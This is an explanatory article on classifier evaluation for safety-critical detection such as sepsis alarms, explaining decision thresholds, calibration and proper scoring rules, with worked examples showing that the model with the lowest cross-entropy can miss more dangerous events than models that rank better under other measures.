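# Choosing a classifier for safety-critical use: why the lowest cross-entropy can mislead, and how precision, recall and F1 trade off

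## Predicted probabilities, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes. In safety-critical work, one class is usually a rare and dangerous event, such as sepsis in a hospital patient or a pedestrian in the path of an automated car, and the other is everything else. Developers typically train several candidate models on past cases with known outcomes, score each on cases held back from training, and keep the one with the best score.

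Different scores can put different models first. Cross-entropy, the loss that many classifiers minimise during training, measures the quality of the predicted probabilities. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a kind of average of precision and recall) are calculated from the yes-or-no decisions based on those probabilities, and each counts a different mix of mistakes. The model with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore miss more dangerous events than a model with a higher loss. Explaining how this happens requires distinguishing between the probability, the decision and the harm from a wrong decision.

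### From a probability to a flag

Most classifiers decide in two stages, which Ferrer (2022) treats separately in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. The first stage computes a score for the case, usually meant as the probability that the case is an event. The second stage flags the case if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise lets it pass. A flag might mean a nurse's visit in one system and hard braking in another.

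*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, compares predicting a probability and then choosing a class to forecasting rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. Either stage can change without the other. For example, a patient with a predicted sepsis probability of 0.07 is flagged at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.5.

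Once the truth is known, every case falls into one of four cells. An event with a flag is a true positive (TP), and an event without one is a miss, or false negative (FN). A non-event with a flag is a false alarm, or false positive (FP), and a non-event without one is a true negative (TN). Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, give an example from card fraud that shows how odd these counts can look when events are rare. About 1 transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the detector is right about 99% of the fraudulent transactions and 99% of the legitimate ones. For 100,000 transactions that works out as follows:

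| | Fraudulent (event) | Legitimate (no event) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 99 (TP) | 999 (FP) | 1,098 |
| No flag | 1 (FN) | 98,901 (TN) | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The common measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence, the share of all cases that are events: (TP + FN) / all cases = 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%.
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / all cases = 99,000 / 100,000 = 99%.
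- Recall, the share of events that get a flag: TP / (TP + FN) = 99 / 100 = 99%. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and engineers often say detection rate.
- Specificity, the share of non-events that get no flag: TN / (TN + FP) = 98,901 / 99,900 = 99%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are events: TP / (TP + FP) = 99 / 1,098 = 9%.

An investigator checking the flagged transactions would find that 91% of them were legitimate. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate transactions, but there are so many of those that the false flags far outnumber the 99 real frauds. If half of all transactions were fraudulent, the same detector would have a precision of 99%, with recall and specificity unchanged. Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the population, so a figure measured in one population doesn't apply to another where events are rarer.

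Accuracy is a worse measure here. A detector that never flagged anything would be right on all 99,900 legitimate transactions, giving it an accuracy of 99.9%, higher than the working detector's, even though it would catch no fraud.

The test set fixes the numbers of events and non-events, so only two of the four counts can vary freely between classifiers. Hand and colleagues point out that any single measure must combine those two counts into one number, which loses some information, and that so many measures exist because there are many ways to combine them.

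### Calibration and discrimination

Predicted probabilities can be judged on discrimination and calibration before anyone chooses a threshold. Discrimination is the extent to which a model gives higher probabilities to events than to non-events, so it depends only on the order of the cases. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn event gets a higher probability than a randomly drawn non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the disease.

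*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a model for aggressive prostate cancer whose predictions are all divided by ten. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too. But if the original predictions were right, a man whose risk is 40% is now given a figure of 4% and declines a biopsy he ought to have. If doctors biopsy at 10%, only men who were certain to have aggressive cancer would get one. In the same example, 10% of the men have aggressive cancer, so a model that assigned 10% to every man would be well calibrated but would not distinguish higher-risk men from lower-risk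 men.

Real models show milder versions of this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two heart-risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Someone choosing on AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham for its 0.005 advantage, even though it overestimates risk and selects nearly twice as many men.

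In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for deep vein thrombosis had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but one overestimated the probabilities in part of the risk range and another underestimated them.

### The exchange rate and the best threshold

Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad the two errors are relative to each other. Let K be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Vickers and colleagues call this kind of ratio an exchange rate, by analogy with a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so must convert one into the other to calculate profit.

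To derive the best threshold from K, we assign a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, K to a miss and 0 to a correct decision. We then consider a single case with a trustworthy event probability p.

- Flagging it is a mistake only if there is no event, so the expected cost is 1 - p.
- Leaving it alone is a mistake only if there is an event, so the expected cost is K × p.

Flagging is worthwhile when K × p is at least 1 - p. Adding p to both sides gives (1 + K) × p ≥ 1, and so p must reach 1/(1 + K). A case with a probability of 0.03 shows what this does in practice:

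| K | Threshold 1/(1 + K) | Expected cost of a flag at p = 0.03 | Expected cost of no flag | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 | No flag |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.57 | No flag |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.97 | Flag |

Rearranging the formula gives K = (1 - t)/t, so any choice of threshold t implies a value of K. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10% and a K of 9. The ratio of one cancer per 10 biopsies applies to cases right at the threshold. Cases well above it are more likely to be cancer, so with a calibrated model the precision over all flagged cases should be higher than 10%.

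Reasonable people can choose quite different values of K. For a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, or K from 19 down to 1.5. K can also be less than 1. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, applies the same derivation to the choice between keeping a kidney on the usual sequence of offers and routing it off that sequence. In its main results, a kidney wrongly taken off the sequence counts as half as bad as one wrongly kept on it, so K is 1/2 and the threshold for keeping a kidney on is 2/3.

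The rule has a long history in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. K is B/H, and setting the cost of correct decisions to zero just simplifies the calculation. When a doctor can also order a further test, one threshold is not enough, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two.

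*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard machine-learning reference for the rule, defines the best prediction as the one with the lowest expected cost, even if the other class is more probable. One of its examples shows that K can vary from case to case. Suppose a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, while it loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. For a $100 payment, B is 120 and H is 22, so K is about 5.5 and the bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above about 0.15. For a $1,000 payment, K is 25.5 and the threshold drops to about 0.04.

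### When the probability is off

The threshold formula works only if the predicted probabilities are trustworthy. It can leave out prevalence because a calibrated p already reflects it. Developers who deal with rare events often deliberately train on equal numbers of events and non-events, and the model's scores then no longer reflect the real prevalence. If the real prevalence is 1%, a score of 0.5 from such a model corresponds to a real probability of about 0.01, because the odds must be divided by 99. With K = 19, the right threshold for the real probability is 0.05, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.84. A team that applied 0.05 to the raw scores would get far too many false alarms.

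Elkan gives the general correction, but recommends that developers using the methods studied in that paper (Bayesian classifiers and decision trees) train on the unaltered data and account for costs afterwards, when making decisions. Some methods still produce distorted probabilities. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features of a case as independent within each class, tends to rank cases correctly but push its probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The formula then gives the wrong threshold, and Elkan advises using data to search for one that works. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that this search amounts to recalibrating the model and then applying the formula.

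### The default of 0.5

Much software sets the threshold without taking K as an input. In scikit-learn, the standard prediction function flags a case when its probability exceeds 0.5, a hard-coded rule that the library's guide calls "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In the guide's insurance example, the best threshold by the company's measure of utility was around 0.02.

A threshold of 0.5 means K = 1. For a sepsis alarm, that treats missing a case of sepsis as no worse than checking one patient unnecessarily. Predicting the more probable class rests on the same assumption, and Ferrer shows that it is optimal only when all errors are equally serious. Accuracy also rests on this assumption, because it weights misses and false alarms equally. When events are rare, few cases may reach a predicted probability of 0.5, so a sensible model can appear to detect nothing.

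Some researchers deliberately use a threshold of 0.5. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, which is about detecting a drug-resistant bacterium in wounds, uses it as a "neutral" reference point for reporting and notes that it is not an optimal clinical boundary. But a threshold of 0.5 weights the two kinds of error equally, which is as much a judgement about harm as any other weighting, so it is not really neutral.

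### Training, choosing and setting the threshold

Developers often ask one number to do three jobs that have little in common.

During training, the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss. Accuracy is a poor guide for these adjustments because a tiny change in one probability rarely moves a case across the threshold, so accuracy usually stays the same. Cross-entropy, however, changes smoothly with every probability. According to Flores and colleagues, practitioners use such losses largely for this mathematical convenience.

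A score for choosing among finished models no longer needs to be smooth, and it should reflect how the hospital or the car will use the model. In practice, researchers seem to choose the score out of habit. Flores and colleagues used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and see how researchers evaluate binary classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, with a share above 50%, while cross-entropy stayed below 5%.

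The threshold depends on K, which can change long after training ends. If a hospital gets a cheaper follow-up test, a false alarm does less harm, so K goes up and the threshold should come down. If the model is calibrated, developers can change the threshold without retraining, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls "immensely useful". They can also base the threshold on a fixed budget or a minimum recall instead of costs, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) mention in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. scikit-learn warns developers never to tune the threshold on the data that trained the model, since a cut-off that fits that data too closely may do badly on new cases.

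A team can choose the wrong classifier if it compares the candidates at a different threshold from the one it will use. Suppose it will run the classifier at a threshold of 0.05 because a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it ranks the candidates by accuracy at 0.5, it may reject the one that performs best at 0.05.

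## What cross-entropy rewards, and what a proper scoring rule guarantees

Cross-entropy compares each predicted probability directly with what happened and needs no threshold, so a team can calculate it before anyone has settled on a value for K. The true probabilities also provably score at least as well, on average, as any other predictions. But that proof concerns a perfect model, and it doesn't establish which of the imperfect models available to a team will make the best decisions, even if one has the lowest loss.

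### Two scores for a predicted probability

Let p be the predicted probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a single case, the two most common scores are:

- Cross-entropy (log loss): -ln p if the event happened, and -ln(1 - p) if it didn't.
- Brier score: (p - y)².

A model's score on a test set is the mean over all cases, and lower is better. Both scores depend only on the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome:

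| Probability given to the actual outcome | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0% | infinite | 1 |

Towards the bottom of the table, the Brier score levels off near its maximum of 1, while cross-entropy rises by another 2.3 for every tenfold drop in the predicted probability. If the event happens, a prediction of 0.1% therefore gets a noticeably higher penalty than one of 1% under cross-entropy, but almost the same penalty under the Brier score.

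Minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls the most popular method for estimating probability distributions.

When events are rare, the average cross-entropy and the Brier score are both small even for a useless model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are events and a model gives every case a 1% probability. The events contribute 100 × 4.61 = 461 to the summed cross-entropy and the non-events contribute 9,900 × 0.01005 = 99, for a total of 560, or 0.056 per case. The Brier score is 0.0099. A cross-entropy of 0.05 would be very good if half the cases were events, but here it is barely better than giving every case 1%. Flores and colleagues mention a simple remedy, the skill score, which rescales the result so that a naive baseline gets 0% and a perfect model gets 100%.

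### Why nothing beats the true probability

Suppose an event has true probability q. A scoring rule is proper if no prediction has a lower expected score than q, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, say the benefit is honest and careful forecasting, since a forecaster who believes the probability is q cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything else.

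Some natural-looking scores fail this test, such as the absolute difference between p and y. The expected value of this difference is q(1 - p) + (1 - q)p, which equals q + p(1 - 2q). If q is below 50%, this is lowest at p = 0, so a sepsis model scored this way would minimize its expected loss by predicting 0% for every patient whose risk was below 50%.

Cross-entropy passes, and the proof takes three steps:

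1. With probability q the loss is -ln p, and otherwise it is -ln(1 - p). The expected loss is therefore -q ln p - (1 - q) ln(1 - p).
2. The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p - q)/(p(1 - p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the only minimum is at p = q.
3. Subtracting the value at the minimum leaves the excess loss from predicting p instead of q: q ln(q/p) + (1 - q) ln((1 - q)/(1 - p)).

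The excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. For the Brier score, the expected value is q(1 - q) + (p - q)², so the excess is the squared error in the probability.

Cross-entropy penalises underestimating a small risk more than overestimating it by the same amount, whereas the Brier score penalises both errors equally. If a patient's true risk is 5%, the excess cross-entropy is 0.041 for a prediction of 1% and 0.011 for a prediction of 9%, while the excess Brier score is 0.0016 for both. Penalising underestimates more seems right for safety work, but the ratio of 3.6 between the two cross-entropy penalties comes from the shape of the logarithm, not from an assessment of harm to patients.

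The "true probability" here depends on the available information. A model that sees only a patient's heart rate can at best give the probability of sepsis among patients with that heart rate. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that a scoring rule for predictions from features is proper exactly when the probabilities conditional on those features have the lowest expected score.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If each of 10,000 cases has a true probability of 1% and 110 events happen by chance, a model that predicts 1.1% for every case will have a lower cross-entropy than one that predicts the true 1%.

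### Large savings that change no decision

A model's cross-entropy can fall a good deal without changing any decision. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 cases are events, and that the threshold is 5%, which corresponds to K = 19. A team lowers a model's predictions for the 9,900 non-events from 2% to 1%. Both predictions are below the threshold, so no decision changes, but the loss on each non-event falls from 0.0202 to 0.0101, which reduces the total loss by about 100.

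To reduce the loss by the same amount on the events, the team would have to raise about 44 of them from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that lowers the loss by 2.30 units each. Neither improvement changes any flags, because all these predictions are below 5% both before and after the change.

Conversely, a change that rescues every missed event may save much less. Raising all 100 events from 4% to 6% turns 100 misses into 100 detections, but saves only 100 × ln(6/4), or about 41 units. Two made-up models, each with just two levels of prediction, put these changes side by side:

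| | 1%/4% model | 2%/6% model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for each non-event | 1% | 2% |
| Prediction for each event | 4% | 6% |
| Summed cross-entropy | 421 | 481 |
| Cross-entropy per case | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Events flagged at a threshold of 5% | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms at a threshold of 5% | 0 | 0 |

At the team's intended threshold, the 1%/4% model misses every event despite its lower cross-entropy, while the 2%/6% model makes no mistakes. Real models won't separate events from non-events this cleanly, but the same trade-off can occur on a smaller scale whenever non-events vastly outnumber events.

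### Cross-entropy as a sum of decision costs

To state exactly which decisions cross-entropy reflects, we first rescale the penalties used to derive the best threshold, which were 1 for a false alarm and K for a miss. Dividing both by 1 + K doesn't change which decision is better. The penalty becomes c = 1/(1 + K) for a false alarm and 1 - c for a miss, and the best threshold is also c. With K = 19, for example, the penalty is 0.05 for a false alarm and 0.95 for a miss.

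Suppose the same model has one user for each threshold c between 0 and 1, and each user flags a case when p is at least c. We can weight each user's loss on a single case by 1/(c(1 - c)) and add up the weighted losses.

- If the case is an event, every user with c above p misses it, at a cost of 1 - c. After multiplication by the weight, that cost becomes 1/c. The integral of 1/c from p to 1 is -ln p.
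- If the case is not an event, every user with c at or below p has a false alarm, at a cost of c. After weighting, that becomes 1/(1 - c), and the integral from 0 to p is -ln(1 - p).

These are the two halves of cross-entropy. A model's cross-entropy is its total decision cost over every possible threshold, with weights 1/(c(1 - c)).

With equal weights, the same steps give (1 - p)²/2 for an event and p²/2 for a non-event, so the Brier score is twice the average decision cost. Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of 2, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, remove the factor by setting the costs at 2c and 2(1 - c). The factor doesn't affect rankings, but it matters when reading a Brier score as a cost.

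Any non-negative weights produce a proper score. At each threshold c, no prediction has a lower average cost than the true probability, so the same is true for a weighted sum of these costs. The score is strictly proper if the weights are positive almost everywhere. Conversely, subject to technical conditions, every proper score for a binary outcome is a weighted sum of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this to the way a Fourier transform builds a function out of simple waves.

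Flores and colleagues trace the idea to Shuford and colleagues, who wrote proper scores as integrals in 1966. In 1971 Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution, and in 1989 Schervish recognised the integral as a sum over decision problems with different costs. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a version of the theorem that requires no continuity. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several forecasts, confirms the cross-entropy weights numerically. In one simulation, the shortfall of a plain average of the forecasts was 0.0891 bits per round, whether calculated from the log score or from the weighted decision costs.

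Savage's form of the result, which Dimitriadis and colleagues also describe, gives the weights behind any smooth proper score. When the prediction equals the true probability q, the expected score is a function of q, and the weight at threshold q is the negative of its second derivative. For the Brier score, the expected score is q(1 - q), so the weight is 2 at every threshold. For cross-entropy, it is -q ln q - (1 - q) ln(1 - q), so the weight is 1/(q(1 - q)).

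The sum over thresholds explains why the earlier reductions in cross-entropy changed no flags at the 5% threshold. Lowering the predicted probability of a non-event from 2% to 1% helps only users with thresholds between 1% and 2%, for whom a miss is roughly 50 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the predicted probability of an event from 0.1% to 1% helps only users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. Cross-entropy gives both groups large weights, even if the hospital has no such users.

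A model with a very small excess loss can't do badly for any user, whatever their threshold c. If p and q fall on opposite sides of c, the wrong decision causes |q - c| more expected harm than the right one, and this difference is at most |p - q|. By Pinsker's inequality, |p - q| is at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

For rare events, this limit is too loose to be of much use. With a prevalence of 1% and c = 0.05, a detector that never flags anything has an average cost of 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 per case. To guarantee an extra cost below that, the average excess would have to be under 2 × 0.0095², or about 0.0002. By comparison, a model that gives every case a probability of 1% has a cross-entropy of 0.056. The excess also can't be determined from a test set, because the cross-entropy measured there is the sum of the excess and the unknown loss that even the true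 probabilities would incur.

### Where the weight falls

The weights show how much each score counts the users in different ranges:

| Threshold c | K | Share of Brier weight | Cross-entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 999 to 99 | 0.9% | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 99 to 9 | 9% | 2.4 |
| 10% to 50% | 9 to 1 | 40% | 2.2 |
| 50% to 90% | 1 to 1/9 | 40% | 2.2 |
| 90% to 99% | 1/9 to 1/99 | 9% | 2.4 |
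| 99% to 99.9% | 1/99 to 1/999 | 0.9% | 2.3 |

The cross-entropy column gives amounts instead of shares because the weights add up to infinity as c approaches 0 or 1. Flores and colleagues point out that cross-entropy spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the cost ratio. Each tenfold step in K therefore counts the same, whether from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The Brier score gives only 10% of its weight to thresholds below 10%, where many safety-critical systems operate.

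Both weightings are symmetric about 50%, so half of the weight lies where K is below 1, meaning that a false alarm is worse than a miss. Hardly anyone would hold that view about a sepsis alarm or a pedestrian detector. Medical statisticians have made much the same complaint about the Brier score, and one response is to use scores limited to a range of plausible thresholds.

How much this symmetry matters depends on the models being compared. For the model that gives every case 1%, thresholds above 50% account for 25 of the 99 units in its summed Brier score and 69 of the 560 units in its summed cross-entropy. But if neither of two models gives any case more than 50%, both miss every event at those thresholds and receive the same penalty, which cancels out in the comparison. The symmetry becomes a problem when one model gives some cases high probabilities, because the accuracy of those predictions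 can then outweigh performance near the threshold the team will use.

The large weights at the extremes make cross-entropy sensitive to predictions near 0 or 1. Predicting 2% when the true probability is 1% gives an excess of 0.0031, about 16 times the excess from predicting 51% when the true probability is 50%. If an event predicted at exactly 0% happens even once, the average becomes infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a wrong prediction of zero as "an unforgivable sin".

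An infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens has some merit in safety work, because no positive threshold will catch that event. Still, one such event shouldn't outweigh the evidence from thousands of other cases. If developers replace zeros with a tiny number to keep the penalty finite, its size depends on the number they pick. The penalty is 34.5 with 10⁻¹⁵ and 13.8 with 10⁻⁶, a difference that could change the ranking of two close models.

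Accuracy and the AUC also fit into this scheme. Accuracy puts all of its weight on a threshold of 50%, so it is proper but not strictly proper, since any two predictions on the same side of 50% get the same score. For a calibrated model, the AUC is a weighted sum of decision costs, but the weights come from the model's own predictions. The AUC can therefore weight costs differently for two models, even though the harm from a missed cancer doesn't depend on which model a hospital uses. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* calls this distribution of costs undesirable, and Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the statistician David Hand as saying that such a dependence "is absurd".

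### Calibration and discrimination in one number

A proper score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it is possible to separate them. Dimitriadis and colleagues do so by recalibrating the model on the test data. They replace its predictions with the best-fitting probabilities that never reverse the order of the cases, and then compare three scores: that of the original predictions, that of the recalibrated ones, and that of a constant prediction equal to the prevalence. The result is

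score = miscalibration - discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much the score improves after recalibration. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated predictions score than the constant prediction. Uncertainty is the constant prediction's score, which is the same for all models on the same test set.

For the 1%/4% and 2%/6% models, recalibration would turn every prediction for an event into 100% and every prediction for a non-event into 0%, so both recalibrated losses are zero. Discrimination is 0.056 for both models, which cancels the uncertainty of 0.056, so each model's cross-entropy is entirely miscalibration, 0.042 for the 1%/4% model and 0.048 for the 2%/6% model. The lower loss of the 1%/4% model is therefore not evidence that it tells events from non-events any better, and the difference would disappear if the team recalibrated both models before comparing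 them.

Whether to count miscalibration against a model depends on how the team will set the threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on one data set. Naive Bayes has the higher AUC (0.791 against 0.671), but it also has the worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231). They then calculate the expected loss over a uniform range of costs in two ways:

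| How users set the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the cost proportion c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of positive predictions equals c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

If users take the probabilities at face value, the losses equal the Brier scores and the decision tree is better. Naive Bayes is better when they use the model only to rank cases, and its loss is then the lowest of the four. Judging a model by its Brier score or cross-entropy therefore assumes that people will apply the threshold formula directly to the model's output, in addition to an assumption about costs. A team that plans to recalibrate should score the recalibrated model.

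### Why two strictly proper scores can disagree

Every strictly proper score ranks the true probabilities first. Waghmare and Ziegel note that these scores can still rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data.

*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) cites a result by Patton that all proper scores rank two forecasts the same way if both are correctly specified and one uses all the information that the other uses. Suppose one sepsis model gives the true risk based on heart rate, and another gives the true risk based on heart rate and a blood test. Every proper score will then rank the blood-test model at least as high as the other. If one model uses the blood test and the other an X-ray, the ranking can depend on the score, even if both models are perfect for the information they have. Estimation error in either model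 can also make the ranking depend on the score.

A plot of decision loss against threshold, which meteorologists and statisticians call a Murphy curve, shows whether the choice of proper score can change which model ranks higher. If one model's curve is below the other's at every threshold, that model ranks higher under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the score weights the thresholds.

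The curves of the two made-up models cross. The 1%/4% model costs less at thresholds between 1% and 2%, where the 2%/6% model has 9,900 false alarms, and it costs more between 4% and 6%, where it misses all 100 events. Everywhere else they tie. The weights decide which range counts for more:

| | Advantage of the 1%/4% model (thresholds of 1% to 2%) | Advantage of the 2%/6% model (thresholds of 4% to 6%) |
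|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | 100.5 | 40.5 |
| Summed Brier score | 3.0 | 3.8 |

In this example, choosing by cross-entropy gives the model that misses every positive case at a 5% threshold, while choosing by Brier score gives the model that catches them all. The Brier score does better here only because it gives less weight to very low thresholds, so it isn't safer in general.

In a comparison of four sources of day-ahead solar flare forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.184 for the Korean Space Weather Agency and 0.193 for a system from Trinity College Dublin. Lower is better, so the Korean forecasts rank ahead. They are also better calibrated (miscalibration of 0.007 against 0.034), but the Dublin system discriminates better (0.052 against 0.035) and has the lower loss at decision thresholds up to about 30%. An operator who considers a missed flare at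 least three times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the Dublin system, despite its worse Brier score.

Cross-entropy ranks Dublin first, with 0.587, but the Korean figure is infinite, so the Korean forecasts must have given zero probability to at least one outcome that happened. That alone would have produced the same ranking, however good the other Korean forecasts were.

A good overall score can also hide a weakness just below an alarm level. Loveday and colleagues, at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, compared automated thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical waters north of Australia with the official forecasts, which meteorologists had edited by hand. The official forecasts had the better Brier score. But the meteorologists regularly capped probabilities just under 30% to keep them consistent with a separate outlook that used 30% as the boundary for "thunderstorms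 likely". One day ahead, the official forecasts were at least as good as the automated ones at most thresholds, but worse for anyone acting at a threshold between 22% and 29%.

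## Three models on one test set: a different winner under each measure

The 1%/4% and 2%/6% models separated events from non-events perfectly, which real detectors hardly ever do. A more realistic example needs models that make mistakes. Suppose a team tests three invented models, A, B and C, on the same 10,000 hospital patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis. Each model sorts the patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group and gives everyone in a group the same probability:

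| Model and group | Predicted probability | Cases | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 60/62 = 96.8% | 62 | 60 | 96.8% |
| A, low | 40/9,938 = 0.40% | 9,938 | 40 | 0.40% |
| B, high | 95/600 = 15.8% | 600 | 95 | 15.8% |
| B, low | 5/9,400 = 0.05% | 9,400 | 5 | 0.05% |
| C, high | 99% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| C, low | 0.001% | 9,900 | 20 | 0.20% |

A and B are perfectly calibrated on this test set. C is overconfident in both directions. A fifth of the cases it rates as near-certain events are not events, and events in its low-probability group are about 200 times as common as it predicts.

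Any threshold from 0.5% to 15% separates the two groups in all three models, so each flags only its high group. These thresholds correspond to exchange rates K from 199 down to about 6.

### Scoring the models

The cross-entropy of model A has four parts:

1. The 60 events in the high group cost -ln(60/62) = 0.033 each, or 2.0 in total.
2. The 2 non-events in the high group cost -ln(2/62) = 3.43 each, or 6.9.
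3. The 40 events in the low group cost -ln(40/9,938) = 5.52 each, or 220.6.
4. The 9,898 non-events in the low group cost -ln(9,898/9,938) = 0.0040 each, or 39.9.

The sum is 269.4, which is 0.0269 per case. The table below gives this and the other measures for all three models and for one that predicts 1% for every patient. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which for model A is 2 × 0.968 × 0.60 / (0.968 + 0.60) = 0.741.

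| Measure | A | B | C | 1% for everyone | Best of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0269 | 0.0305 | 0.0323 | 0.056 | A |
| Brier score | 0.0042 | 0.0085 | 0.0040 | 0.0099 | C |
| Accuracy | 0.9958 | 0.9490 | 0.9960 | 0.99 | C |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.158 | 0.80 | undefined | A |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | B |
| F1 | 0.741 | 0.271 | 0.80 | 0 | C |

The figures for A, B and C hold at any threshold from 0.5% to 15%. The last four figures for the 1% model hold only at thresholds above 1%, because at or below 1% the model flags everyone.

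Model A has the lowest cross-entropy but misses 40 of the 100 patients with sepsis. Model B misses only 5, but it ranks last on the Brier score, accuracy, precision and F1. Its accuracy is 4 percentage points below the 1% model's, even though the 1% model detects none of the patients with sepsis. B has the highest AUC, at 0.95, compared with 0.90 for C and 0.80 for A. Some margins are tiny. For example, C beats A on accuracy with 40 errors to A's 42.

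Splitting each model's cross-entropy by type of case shows why it puts the models in this order:

| Summed cross-entropy from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a flag | 2.0 | 175.1 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 6.9 | 87.0 | 92.1 |
| Missed events | 220.6 | 37.7 | 230.3 |
| Non-events without a flag | 39.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 269.4 | 304.8 | 323.3 |

More than half of B's loss comes from events that it catches. A patient with a predicted risk of 15.8% gets a visit from the nurse at any threshold up to 15%, but if that patient has the event, it still adds 1.84 units to B's cross-entropy loss. C misses half as many events as A, yet its misses add more to its loss, because each has a predicted risk of 0.001% and adds 11.5 units, while each of A's has a predicted risk of 0.40% and adds 5.5. Under the Brier score, both kinds of miss add almost exactly 1, so the number of misses matters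 more and C comes out ahead.

Rankings of real models also depend on the measure. Hand and colleagues trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine on two public data sets and ranked them by ten measures, all based on yes-or-no decisions. The order changed radically from one measure to another. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, say such differences are expected because the measures penalise errors differently. The best model doesn't always change, though. Among the four sources of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had the best Brier score, cross-entropy and misclassification rate. The choice of measure hardly mattered because its forecasts combined good calibration with the best discrimination.

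When different models win under different measures, a team still needs to know why a detector misses events in order to catch more of them. The cause can be a misplaced threshold, poor ranking or inaccurate probabilities, and each has a different remedy.

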